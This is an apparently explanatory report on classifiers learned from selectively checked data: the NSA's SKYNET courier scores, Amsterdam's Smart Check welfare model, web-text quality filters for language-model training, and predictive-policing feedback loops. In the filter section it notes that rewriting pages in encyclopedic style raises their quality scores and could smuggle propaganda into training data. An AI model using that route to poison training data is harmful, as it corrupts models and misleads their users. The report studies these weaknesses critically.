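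The lower false-alarm rate is still evidence of an improvement, because the researchers measured it on the original couriers, whom the filter had not selected. But the mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1/rank over the couriers and depends mostly on the highest-placed ones, got slightly worse, falling from 1/9.9 to 1/14. The final slide lists the improved false-alarm rate with the earlier, better mean reciprocal rank of "~1/10".

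NSA researchers also judged the forest by how many of its highest-scoring phones the agency was already watching. They found 21 in the top 500, about 33 times as many as in a random 500, and concluded that they were "on the right track". This test treats analysts' earlier decisions as correct. If those analysts had been watching the wrong people, a forest that picked out similar people would still do well. The test also can't distinguish unknown couriers from ordinary travelers among the owners of the other 479 phones.

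The category of targets was also much broader than couriers. The part of the list that The Intercept could read included alleged Taliban members, members of Pakistan's intelligence service and someone described only as a "Sikh Extremist".

Among phones that had traveled to Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan. He was Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad and had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times. The slide describes him as a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied. He already had a watch-list number, so he was under suspicion before the forest scored his phone. But a reporter who covers al-Qaeda may travel to the same cities as its couriers and call some of the same people, and none of the features recorded the reason for a trip.

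### What Ball criticized and how others replied

Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, thought there were far too few known terrorists to train and test such a model. He also said, according to Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*, that the results would be worthless if the agency had trained and tested the model on the same records. He told SC Magazine that random forests were a good algorithm, but that the training data was insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation inadequate.

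The criticism of the sample is hard to dispute, since the seven couriers the agency had identified may differ from those it had not. The criticism of the testing may be only partly right. The researchers held out each courier, but the slides don't show whether they also held out the random phones. If they didn't, the forest had already been trained to give those phones low scores, and the false-alarm rate among the other 54.9 million would be higher than 0.18% or 0.008%.

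The slides don't show that any score led to a drone strike, and other commentators objected to the suggestion that the scores had chosen targets. A second presentation among The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) documents lists the courier models as one of many tools, alongside simple searches for people who often swap SIM cards or only receive calls. It also calls for a "human in the loop" to evaluate the travel reports. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* considers it unlikely that programs like SKYNET selected targets on their own; they were more likely one source of intelligence among several. The NSA declined to tell The Intercept how it used the results.

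If analysts read only the top 500, they were using a much stricter cut-off than the one behind the figures of 99,000 and 4,400. Those figures therefore describe the classifier at one setting, not the number of people it put in danger.

Human review doesn't settle how much doubt is acceptable. Just Security points to a legal dispute about this. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires treating a person whose status is in doubt as a civilian, while the US Defense Department's law of war manual rejects that legal presumption. In this report's terms, the two sides disagree about t.

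### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019, Amsterdam began developing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications needed a closer look. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Each investigation had a result, so the training data contained checked negatives as well as checked positives. Smart Check is therefore a case of selective checking, not positive-unlabeled learning. Its training data left out people whom nobody had investigated.

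According to Lighthouse Reports, the city wanted to investigate fewer applicants but reject a higher share of those it investigated. It also wanted to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than its caseworkers. The label was "investigation worthy", a term the city admitted was open to interpretation. The model used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postal codes. The model flagged any application with a score above 0.56.

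Write a = 1 if someone investigated the applicant. By Bayes' rule, a model trained on investigations estimates

P(y = 1 | x, a = 1) = P(y = 1 | x) · P(a = 1 | x, y = 1) / P(a = 1 | x).

The last fraction compares how often caseworkers investigate applicants who made errors with how often they investigate all applicants with the same features. If they choose at random among people with the same features, the fraction is 1 and the model is correct, even if they investigate some groups far more than others. Checked negatives have the same advantage here as recorded absences in a wildlife survey. But caseworkers may notice things that aren't in the file, such as an odd bank statement, and their suspicions may be more accurate for some groups than others.

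Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, and 50 in each group have made serious errors. Caseworkers investigate 80 people in A on good evidence and 200 in B on weak suspicion, and find 40 errors in each group. Because 50% of the investigations in A find errors and only 20% in B do, a model trained on the investigations would score A as 2.5 times as risky, though errors are equally common in both. Selective checking can therefore make a group look safer by comparison because caseworkers investigated more of its members needlessly. If the city had kept only the confirmed errors and compared them with all applicants, both groups would have 40 records per 1,000 and the same score.

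### The first model and its reweighting

The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people if they had no Dutch citizenship, and almost twice as likely if they had a non-Western nationality rather than a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

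The city ran the same test on its caseworkers and found the opposite pattern. The caseworkers were more likely to investigate Dutch nationals and women without cause. As in the example of groups A and B, these needless investigations may have lowered the success rates of Dutch nationals and women in the training data, which would lead the model to score other people higher. Real differences between the groups could have had the same effect, and the results of past investigations aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

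About half the people in Rotterdam's training data had broken a rule, compared with about 21% of the welfare recipients whom officials had picked at random. The data also included people investigated after anonymous tips and groups that officials had singled out, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighborhood. Only 52 people in the data were under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880, yet age was the model's most important feature.

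Whether Amsterdam's first model was biased against foreigners also depended on how one measured bias. Lighthouse Reports compared several definitions.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

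By the first three measures the model treated non-Dutch applicants worse, and by the last one it treated Dutch applicants worse. If groups differ in the share of applications that deserve investigation, a model generally can't equalize all of these measures. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

It then changed the training objective to a weighted loss,

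Σ wᵢ · ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

Among applications worth investigating, the city gave a higher weight to those from people with a Western nationality and a lower weight to those from people with a non-Western nationality. It did the reverse for the remaining applications. Suppose that 50 of 100 investigated Western applicants and 60 of 100 investigated non-Western applicants had been worth investigating. The weighted share worth investigating would be 55% in both groups if Western positives were weighted at 1.10 and Western negatives at 0.90, with weights of about 0.92 and 1.13 for non-Western positives and negatives.

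Here the loss did openly include a judgment about fairness. But that judgment relied on a less visible one, that the difference between the groups came from past mistakes or that the model should ignore the difference even if it was real.

The reweighting removed most of the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities. The city had not tried to correct other biases, and the gap between parents and other applicants widened. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that the model might still discriminate against smaller groups, such as women with a migration background.

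### The 2023 pilot

In 2023 the city piloted the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 new applications. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June through August, while the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of Smart Check, gives April to July. This time the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations, and the chance that an investigation was justified barely changed.

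The cut-off helps to explain the extra investigations. More than half of the training cases were positive, but in practice caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. Assume that exactly half of the training cases were positive, that 7% of new applications deserved investigation, and that positives and negatives otherwise looked the same as in training. The odds for a score of 0.56 then become

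(0.56 / 0.44) · (0.07 / 0.93) = 0.096,

which is a true probability of about 9%. By the earlier formula, acting at 9% treats a missed case as roughly ten times as bad as a needless investigation. The city had set out to reduce needless investigations, and such a ratio was not among its stated goals. To flag only applications with a true probability above 56%, it would have needed a cut-off of about 0.94.

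Lighthouse Reports agrees that the cut-off was too low and that raising it would have been easy. The reversed bias is harder to explain, though chance may account for part of it. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean 98 were wrongly flagged. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six.

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that had shown such bias. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, would have liked about another year to make improvements, but said the city couldn't be sure the model wasn't discriminating. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consulting firm Deloitte.

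### The process it would have replaced

After the pilot, the city went back to caseworkers, who were biased against women and Dutch nationals according to the city's own analysis. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that this was also a decision in favor of a biased process. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents, and noted that nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically.

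Their argument has some force. The city measured its caseworkers' bias only because it was building a model to compare with them. The developers could also change the model's weights and cut-off and measure the effect, which is harder to do with the habits of many caseworkers. In internal tests before the pilot, the model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. But the pilot did not confirm that advantage, so by then the case for the model depended mostly on what further work might achieve.

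The Participation Council, a committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, had opposed the project from the start. It argued in 2022 that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that using an algorithm on every applicant was disproportionate. One member, Anke van der Vliet, agreed that the existing process also discriminated, and said the council had always maintained this, but she didn't consider it a reason to introduce a model.

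Governments often respond to such concerns by saying that a person makes the final decision. In Amsterdam's design, one employee would check each flag, a second would investigate and a third would decide on the benefit. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions told Parliament in October 2026 that it does not use AI or machine learning models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). Because of the word "directly", this does not rule out models whose scores an official reads before referring a claim. Even then, the choice of training cases and features affects which claims the official looks at closely.

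De Zwart objected to the choice of target. He asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied for it. The mathematics would be much the same, with residents already receiving benefits as the confirmed positives and everyone else as the unlabeled pool, but a high score would lead to an offer of money instead of an investigation.

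## What do text-quality filters for language models learn?

A language model learns to predict each next word, or part of a word, from the text before it. Developers take most of the training text from the web, which is full of boilerplate, spam and pornography, so they discard most pages before training. Many decide which pages to keep by classifier-based quality filtering, which has three steps:

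1. Collect a small trusted set of text, such as Wikipedia articles and books.
2. Train a classifier to separate the trusted set from random pages of a web crawl.
3. Score every page in the crawl and keep the ones with the highest scores.

This is the two-sample setting. The trusted documents are the confirmed positives, and the random pages are the unlabeled pool, which contains good pages as well as bad ones.

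### The GPT-3 and DCLM filters

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes an early and influential example, the filter for OpenAI's GPT-3. The trusted set combined Wikipedia, a collection of books, and WebText, a set of pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. The pool was unfiltered text from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The classifier was a logistic regression with the words on each page as features.

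Brown and colleagues did not use a fixed cut-off. They kept a page with score f if a random number from a Pareto distribution was larger than 1 − f. With their setting, α = 9, the chance of keeping the page is

(2 − f)⁻⁹.

The rule always keeps a page with a score of 1. The chance of keeping a page is 42% at a score of 0.9, 2.6% at 0.5 and 0.2% at 0. The rule therefore lets in a few pages that look nothing like the trusted set, as Brown and colleagues intended. Filtering reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes.

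*The Pile* (2021), an open collection of training text, copied the rule but lowered α from 9 to 3 to get as much text as it needed. This kept 24% of the pages, whereas α = 9 would have kept 6%.

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compared many filters on a benchmark called DCLM, which fixes the model and the training procedure so that differences in the results come from the data. The pool for the classifiers was a random sample of web pages that had already passed simple rules against spam and duplicates. The table shows how well models with 7 billion parameters did after training on the pages each filter selected. The score is an average over 22 tests, where 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect answers.

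| Trusted set | Share of pages kept | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 10% | 41.0 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 15% | 39.8 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 20% | 38.7 |
| Mix similar to GPT-3's | 10% | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 |
| OpenWebText2 (a copy of WebText) | 10% | 34.7 |

OpenHermes 2.5 is a set of synthetic instructions and answers for training chat assistants. ELI5 consists of popular posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The trusted set that combined the two beat the conventional ones by at least 3.5 points, and Li and colleagues adopted it with the 10% rule.

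### What is a positive here?

For a text filter, the true class y would have to be something like "useful for training", and nobody has checked any page for that. The OpenHermes answers were never in the crawl, so the probability that they would be recorded there has no meaning. The density ratio still exists, but it need not be proportional to the chance that a page is useful.

A trusted set taken from the web would not solve this, because SCAR would be implausible. A hobbyist's clear guide to repairing a bicycle might be excellent training text, but it has almost no chance of being included in a trusted set of encyclopedia articles and news.

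Some newer filters don't use a trusted set. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) describes how FineWeb-Edu's developers had a large language model grade sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They then trained a much smaller model to reproduce the grades, because running the large one on the whole crawl would cost too much. The training data include low grades as well as high ones, so this is not positive-unlabeled learning. An accurate copy would give each page the average grade of pages with the same features, regardless of how common such pages are in the crawl. It would also reproduce the large model's mistakes.

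### Whose writing gets a high score?

*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) was the first audit of whose writing such a filter favored. OpenAI had not released the GPT-3 filter, so Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description. Their version distinguished trusted text from crawl text with 91.7% accuracy. They ran it on about 910,000 articles from the online newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. School newspapers suit this audit because they are all the same type of publication and can be linked to census data by the school's location.

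For 968 of the schools, they used a regression to relate the average score to the school and its surroundings. With the other factors held equal, each of these differences went with a score about one point higher on a scale from 0 to 100:

- 14 percentage points more of the county's population living in urban areas
- 17 percentage points more of local adults holding a college degree
- home values twice as high
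- four times as many students

These effects are small, but they add up. Suppose one school is in a fully urban county where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $400,000, and an equally large school is in a fully rural county where the figures are 20% and $100,000. By these estimates, the first school's articles would score about 11 points higher. Under GPT-3's rule, raising a page's score from 0.2 to 0.3 increases its chance of being kept from 0.5% to 0.8%. The regression explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

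Subject and style had larger effects. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5.

Better-funded schools may produce better-edited newspapers, and the regression can't rule that out. But the filter also did poorly when Gururangan and colleagues compared it with other standards of quality. It gave news sites with a poor record of accuracy about the same scores as reliable ones. Among 12,100 essays from an English proficiency test, the correlation between the filter's scores and the examiners' grades was only 0.12. Regardless of grade, essays on whether advertisements exaggerate the quality of products scored 67 points higher than essays on the reference topic. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays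 scored lower than fan fiction.

The trusted set helps explain these preferences. In an open copy of WebText, 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents, and large British and American news organizations were among the biggest sources. A classifier trained to separate such text from the rest of the web will tend to give high scores to long, impersonal articles about politics.

School newspapers are a narrow genre, and the sample covered only schools that used one website template. *AboutMe* (2024) applied the same rebuilt filter, along with others, to pages where websites describe themselves. Gururangan and colleagues did not train language models on the filtered text, so their study shows whose writing was more likely to pass the filter but not how the filtering would affect a model.

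### Rare in the crawl or common in the trusted set?

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) studies how quality filtering affects language models. It starts from the fact that an ideal classifier ranks pages by the density ratio, which is how common a kind of page is in the trusted set divided by how common it is in the crawl. A page can therefore score high because its kind is common in the trusted set or because its kind is rare in the crawl.

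Suppose there are only three kinds of text, distributed as follows.

| Kind of text | Share of trusted set | Share of crawl | Density ratio | Share of the top 33% | Share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked exercises | 30% | 3% | 10 | 9% | 100% |
| Ordinary explanations | 60% | 30% | 2 | 91% | 0% |
| Casual chat | 10% | 67% | 0.15 | 0% | 0% |

Most pages in the trusted set are ordinary explanations, but worked exercises rank first because the crawl has so few of them. A developer who keeps the top 3% of pages gets only exercises. One who keeps the top 33% gets ten explanations for every exercise, the same ratio as in the crawl. Neither cutoff reproduces the trusted set, which has two explanations for every exercise.

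Developers often describe the filter as a way to get more text like the trusted set. If that were right, a model trained on the text the filter selects should predict the trusted set better as the filter gets stricter.

To test this, Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on the top-scoring k% of a large web collection, for several values of k and five trusted sets. They always kept enough text to avoid repeating any during training. They measured each model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and its loss on the trusted set, which is lower when the model predicts the text better.

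Accuracy generally improved as the filter got stricter. The exception was a trusted set of mathematical web pages, where accuracy fell again at the strictest settings, perhaps because the selected pages were too specialized. For four of the five trusted sets, however, the loss on the trusted set fell with mild filtering and rose with strict filtering. With two of them, OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, models trained on the most strictly filtered data predicted the trusted set worse than a model trained on the unfiltered collection did.

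Only when the ARC-Easy questions themselves were the trusted set did stricter filtering keep improving both measures.

Information theory gives one way to read the curve. For an ideal model that exactly reproduces the distribution K of the kept text, the average loss on the trusted set T is

H(T) + KL(T ‖ K).

The first term, the entropy of the trusted set, measures how unpredictable its text is and doesn't depend on the filter. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly K represents T. A rising loss therefore suggests that the kept text is moving away from the trusted set. The formula only approximates the loss of a real model. It gives an infinite loss if the filter removes every page of a kind that the trusted set contains, whereas a real model can still partly predict such text from what it learned elsewhere.

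In the three-kind example, removing the chat leaves more training time for explanations and exercises, which together make up 90% of the trusted set. Removing the explanations as well discards the kind of text that makes up most of the trusted set.

### How the filter also filters the trusted set

Nait Saada and colleagues wanted to find out which part of the trusted set the models were predicting worse. They scored the documents in KnowledgePile with the filter's classifier, divided the documents into ten equal bands by score, and measured the loss on each band.

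As the filter got stricter, the loss on the highest-scoring band kept falling, while the loss on the lowest-scoring band rose sharply. The U-shaped curve is the average of these opposite trends. In effect, the filter discards the trusted documents that resemble the crawl and selects pages similar to the other trusted documents.

This can help because a trusted set also contains poor documents, which may be the ones most like ordinary web text. In a numerical representation of the texts' content, the highest-scoring bands of KnowledgePile were closer to the ARC-Easy questions. Nait Saada and colleagues also gave a larger model extra training, and the top tenth of KnowledgePile improved the model's ARC-Easy results more than the same amount of text from the whole set.

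They also compared the filter with importance sampling, which draws pages from the crawl so that their mix matches the trusted set. In the example with three kinds of text, it would select 60% explanations, 30% exercises and 10% chat. When OpenOrca was the trusted set, models trained on the importance-sampled pages predicted OpenOrca better but answered fewer science questions correctly than models trained on the pages the filter selected. When the science questions were the trusted set, matching them closely did improve the answers. Matching the trusted set therefore helps if it represents the task, but a general collection of good text may work better as a guide for removing bad pages.

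Nait Saada and colleagues claim that filtered web text can train a better model than the trusted set itself, even when the trusted set is large enough to train on. OpenOrca was too small for this test, so they used it to select the top 20% of the web collection and treated that selection as a new trusted set. They then filtered the collection again using the new set and kept the top 1%. A model trained on that 1% reached 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for one trained on the new trusted set.

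However, that trusted set was a loosely filtered part of the web, so the experiment shows that a second, much stricter round of filtering improved on the first. It doesn't establish whether web pages would beat an equally large collection of real OpenOrca text.

### Length, style and "educational" value

Filters can also learn proxies for quality, such as length. OpenOrca's documents are shorter than typical web pages, and Nait Saada and colleagues found that the classifier gave shorter documents higher scores. Gururangan and colleagues found that the GPT-3 filter scored longer articles higher. Length is evidently not a stable measure of quality, since its effect depends on which texts the developer compares.

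Changing the lengths in the trusted set didn't remove the bias, but choosing pool documents similar in length to OpenOrca's did. Target-group background corrects species maps in the same way.

Nait Saada and colleagues also proposed a test of whether one set of text is "cleaner" than another. A model trained on the clean set should predict the dirty set better than a model trained on the dirty set itself. This can happen because training is imperfect and clean text may be easier to learn from. When they made text dirtier by shuffling the words in a growing share of documents, the test mostly ordered the sets as expected. But when they ranked text with an OpenOrca filter, text from the middle of the ranking was cleaner by this test than both the bottom 30% and the top 5%, possibly because the middle text was more varied.

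Filters that copy a language model's grades have a similar weakness. In May 2026, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz took 100,000 random web pages and had a language model rewrite them in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information the same. Three filters for educational value then scored both versions.

| Filter | Average score, original | Increase | Average score, rewritten |
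|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 0.30 | 1.49 |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 0.43 | 1.60 |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 0.41 | 1.59 |

With the usual cut-off of 3, between 5% and just over 7% of the pages, depending on the filter, rose from a score of 2 or less to a passing one. In a separate test of FineWeb-Edu across 26 subject areas, the average score rose in all of them. Someone could use the same trick to get propaganda into a model's training data.

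A rewritten page may deserve its higher score, since a well-organized explanation may teach better than a messy one with the same facts. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also acknowledge that the rewriting may have changed more than the style. To see whether the small models or the language model grader were at fault, they asked students to grade 100 pages by the grader's criteria. The students' grades averaged 0.77 points lower than the grader's, which suggests that much of the problem starts with the grader. But these were the pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap for ordinary pages could be smaller.

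### Filters that work across languages

A filter that had learned only the vocabulary of its trusted set would be useless in another language. Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues tested this in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (April 2026). Their classifiers used a numerical representation of text that places words with similar meanings close together, whatever the language. The trusted sets were mostly questions, instructions and answers, with some material from Wikipedia.

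A classifier trained on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic ranked French pages much as a French classifier did, with a rank correlation of 0.88. Turki and colleagues then trained models with 1 billion parameters on the French pages that each classifier selected. Models trained on the Nordic classifier's selection had a higher average accuracy than those trained on the French classifier's.

Training the filter on many languages also helped. For Chinese, average accuracy was 40.2% without a filter, 41.9% with a filter trained only on Chinese, and 42.4% with the multilingual filter. The figures for Spanish were 36.4%, 37.5% and 38.6%. But the multilingual filter also had a broader trusted set, so the extra languages may not account for all of the improvement.

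These results show that the filters do more than match words, but not that they recognize good reasoning or reliable information. Instructions and encyclopedia articles have much the same layout in every language, and Turki and colleagues say they can't tell whether their classifiers respond to meaning or to this shared formatting.

They also tried replacing the random pages in the pool with pages that an earlier classifier had placed between the middle and the top quarter of its ranking. Many of these were fluent but not very useful, so the new classifier had to rely on something other than fluency, and the models for French and Spanish improved.

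### Is a better model enough?

A developer might reply that what a filter has learned doesn't matter as long as the final model is better. Human ideas of quality may also be a poor guide. Li and colleagues asked 16 AI researchers and graduate students to judge whether about 500 web pages would be useful for training. The best and worst filters in one family agreed with these judgments equally well, with an AUC of about 0.73. A filter that prompted a language model to rate pages agreed much better, at about 0.82, but the pages it selected produced a weaker model. If filters are judged only by the final model, giving poems low scores is not a mistake when the model does better without them.

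Testing how candidate texts affect a model may be a better way to choose the trusted set. In *MiniCPM4*, the MiniCPM Team (2025) took a model near the end of its training and trained it on another 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words), 30% of which came from candidate text. The team added the candidate text to the trusted set only if the model's test results improved. Each test took about 110 hours of GPU time, compared with 1,200 for training a model of the same size from scratch on 100 billion tokens.

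With the resulting filter, average accuracy on nine English tests rose from 42.3% to 45.9%. This lets a developer measure how useful text is for training, which a list of respected sources does not.

But a filter can improve a model on some tests and make it worse on others. In the same comparison, the FineWeb-Edu filter raised the average score by 2.3 points and the ARC-Easy score by almost 11, but accuracy on a test of common sense fell by 2.8 points and four other results fell slightly. Nait Saada and colleagues likewise found no trusted set that was best for every test. Stricter filtering isn't always better. Gao trained models on equal amounts of text selected with six settings of a GPT-3-style filter (*An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, 2021), and Gururangan and colleagues report that aggressive filtering made the results worse.

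Some of the gains may also come from the trusted set resembling the tests. Many benchmarks consist of short questions with clear answers, much like OpenHermes and ELI5. Li and colleagues removed passages that overlapped with two of their tests, and the results did not get worse. Leaked questions therefore probably don't explain the improvement, but a model could still benefit from seeing more text in the style of the tests. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that the filter should be seen only as a way to better match a model to its evaluations.

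That may be enough for a developer whose users will mostly ask such questions. A model for the general public also has to understand people who write informally, tell personal stories or come from places that the trusted set hardly covers. Li and colleagues say their benchmark still needs to cover fairness and performance in other languages. If no test includes this kind of writing, a filter can remove it while every reported score rises.

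## What happens when the classifier decides who is checked next?

A text filter usually leaves its own trusted set alone, but a classifier that directs patrols or investigations changes its future training data. Its scores determine where people check, the checks produce new confirmed positives, and the next classifier trains on them. For a true positive with features x, the labeling probability is

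e(x) = v(x) · d(x),

where v(x) is the chance that someone checks the case and d(x) is the chance that the check finds what is there. If the deployer checks the cases with the highest scores, v(x) depends on the previous classifier, and so does e(x).

Suppose next year's observers visit only the 2,000 highest-scoring cells on the example map. All are beside roads, so e(x) for remote cells falls from 0.05 to zero. A classifier trained on that year's records would give remote wetland a score of zero, even though the species lives in 80% of it. Smart Check could have entered a similar loop if Amsterdam had kept it and retrained it on the investigations it prompted.

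### Two districts with equal crime

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modeled the loop as an urn of colored balls. A police force has one officer and two districts, A and B, and the urn works as follows:

1. Each red ball stands for a recorded crime in A, and each black ball for one in B.
2. Every day, the force draws a ball at random, puts it back, and sends the officer to the matching district.
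3. The officer finds a crime there with probability λ_A or λ_B, the district's true crime rate.
4. If the officer finds one, the force adds a ball of that district's color.

Suppose the true rate is 10% in both districts, but past policing has left 60 records for A and 40 for B. Of the next 100 patrols, about 60 go to A and find six crimes, and 40 go to B and find four. The records now stand at 66 and 44, so A still has 60% of them. After 1,000 patrols, they stand at about 120 and 80. Dividing the crimes found by the number of patrols would show the same 10% rate in both districts. But the gap in records has doubled from 20 to 40, which may look like growing evidence that A is worse.

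Chance moves the share a little. Ensign and colleagues use a known result that, with equal rates, A's long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution set by the starting records. Here its density is proportional to

x⁵⁹ (1 − x)³⁹.

The average is 60%, and 95% of draws fall between about 50% and 69%. With starting records of 6 and 4, the same range would be 30% to 86%. The true crime rate doesn't appear in the formula.

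If the force sent every patrol to the district with more records, all the new records would come from A. After 1,000 patrols, A would have 160 records and B would have 40, so A would have 80% of the total.

### When one district has slightly more crime

If the two areas have unequal crime rates, the balls in the urn eventually become almost all one color. With rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, B's share of the patrols approaches 100%. Ensign and colleagues assume the goal is to patrol in proportion to crime, which would give B about 52%.

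The approach to that limit can be extremely slow. Each district's records grow in proportion to its rate and the records it already has, so, ignoring chance,

n_B / 40 = (n_A / 60)^(λ_B / λ_A),

where n_A and n_B are the current numbers of records. Starting from 60 and 40, B would not catch up with A until each had about 3,460 records. At one patrol a day, that would take almost 180 years. For a small difference in crime, the old records therefore matter far more in practice than the eventual runaway.

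Patrols concentrate in one district faster when the system deletes old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with estimates of drug use in two Oakland districts, giving each record a 1% chance of being deleted per day. One district had 56.7% of the drug use, but its share of the patrols approached 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback loop, because residents can call the police whether or not an officer is nearby. Suppose the model gives equal weight to reported crimes and crimes that patrols find, and both follow the true crime rates. If the two districts have equal rates, each district's share of patrols converges to 50%, whatever the starting records. If the rates are 10% and 20%, the model's formula gives the quieter district 27% of the patrols instead of the correct 33%. The loop still exaggerates the difference, but it no longer sends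 nearly all patrols to one district.

### Discounting what patrols find

Ensign and colleagues correct the loop by discarding finds in proportion to how heavily the force searched each district. After each find, the force draws a second ball and adds the new record only if the two colors differ. If A receives a share q of the patrols, the chances of adding a record are

q · λ_A · (1 − q) for A, and (1 − q) · λ_B · q for B.

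The factor q(1 − q) is the same for A and B, so new records arrive in the ratio of their true rates. In the 60–40 example, the force keeps 40% of A's six finds and 60% of B's four, or 2.4 from each. A's share falls from 60% to 55% after about 2,000 patrols.

Weighting each find by 1/v(x), where v(x) is the chance of a patrol, would achieve the same balance without discarding data. These weights resemble the 1/e(x) weights of Bekker and colleagues, except that the deployer can know v(x) because its own system chose the patrols.

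The correction needs three kinds of information:

- how likely the system was to send a patrol to each place, which must be above zero everywhere
- whether each record came from a patrol or from a resident, since discounting residents' reports would introduce a new error
- how well a patrol's finds reflect the true rate in each district

The last is the hardest to obtain. If officers in A stop people for minor offenses that officers in B ignore, d(x) differs between the districts and the corrected urn still overstates crime in A. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might not work if discovered and reported crimes don't follow the true rates.

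The correction was also tested on PredPol, a commercial program that predicted where crime would occur. PredPol's predictions varied wildly between simulated years until the correction was added, which made them fluctuate around the correct ratio, though they were still noisy.

### The Oakland simulation

Kristian Lum and William Isaac had already applied PredPol's published algorithm to drug crime in Oakland, California, in *To predict and serve?* (2016). The algorithm borrows from models of earthquake aftershocks. It predicts the crime rate in place r at time t as

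λ_r(t) = μ_r + Σ θω exp(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

where μ_r is the place's background rate and each recorded crime, at time tᵢ, adds a boost that fades with time. The numbers θ and ω set the size of the boost and how quickly it fades. Nothing in the formula represents how often police patrolled the place.

Lum and Isaac compared police records with estimates of where drug users lived, based on a national health survey and a synthetic population matching the city's demographics. Two areas with mostly non-White and low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them, while estimated drug use was spread much more evenly. In their simulation of every day of 2011, the algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the White rate, even though estimated drug use was roughly equal across these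 groups.

This part of the study shows the effect of uneven records without feedback. To add feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that patrols would find 20% more crime in the targeted places, and added these extra crimes to the training data. The algorithm then predicted a growing gap in crime between the targeted places and the others. Because the 20% was an assumption, the simulation shows how a loop could develop but not how strong one was in any real city.

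Critics objected that people don't always use drugs at home and that PredPol did not predict drug crime. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near a person's home. The feedback result also doesn't depend on the estimates of where people use drugs. Lum and Isaac had chosen drug crime because they could compare police records with a health survey that didn't rely on police data.

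### What deployed systems used

Another objection, from Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, is that most such systems train on crimes that the public reports, such as burglary, and not on arrests. HRDAG correctly answers that reports are uneven too, but uneven reporting alone doesn't create a feedback loop. If residents of one district call the police twice as often for the same amount of crime, the classifier will overstate crime there, but the error won't grow unless patrols also affect what enters the record.

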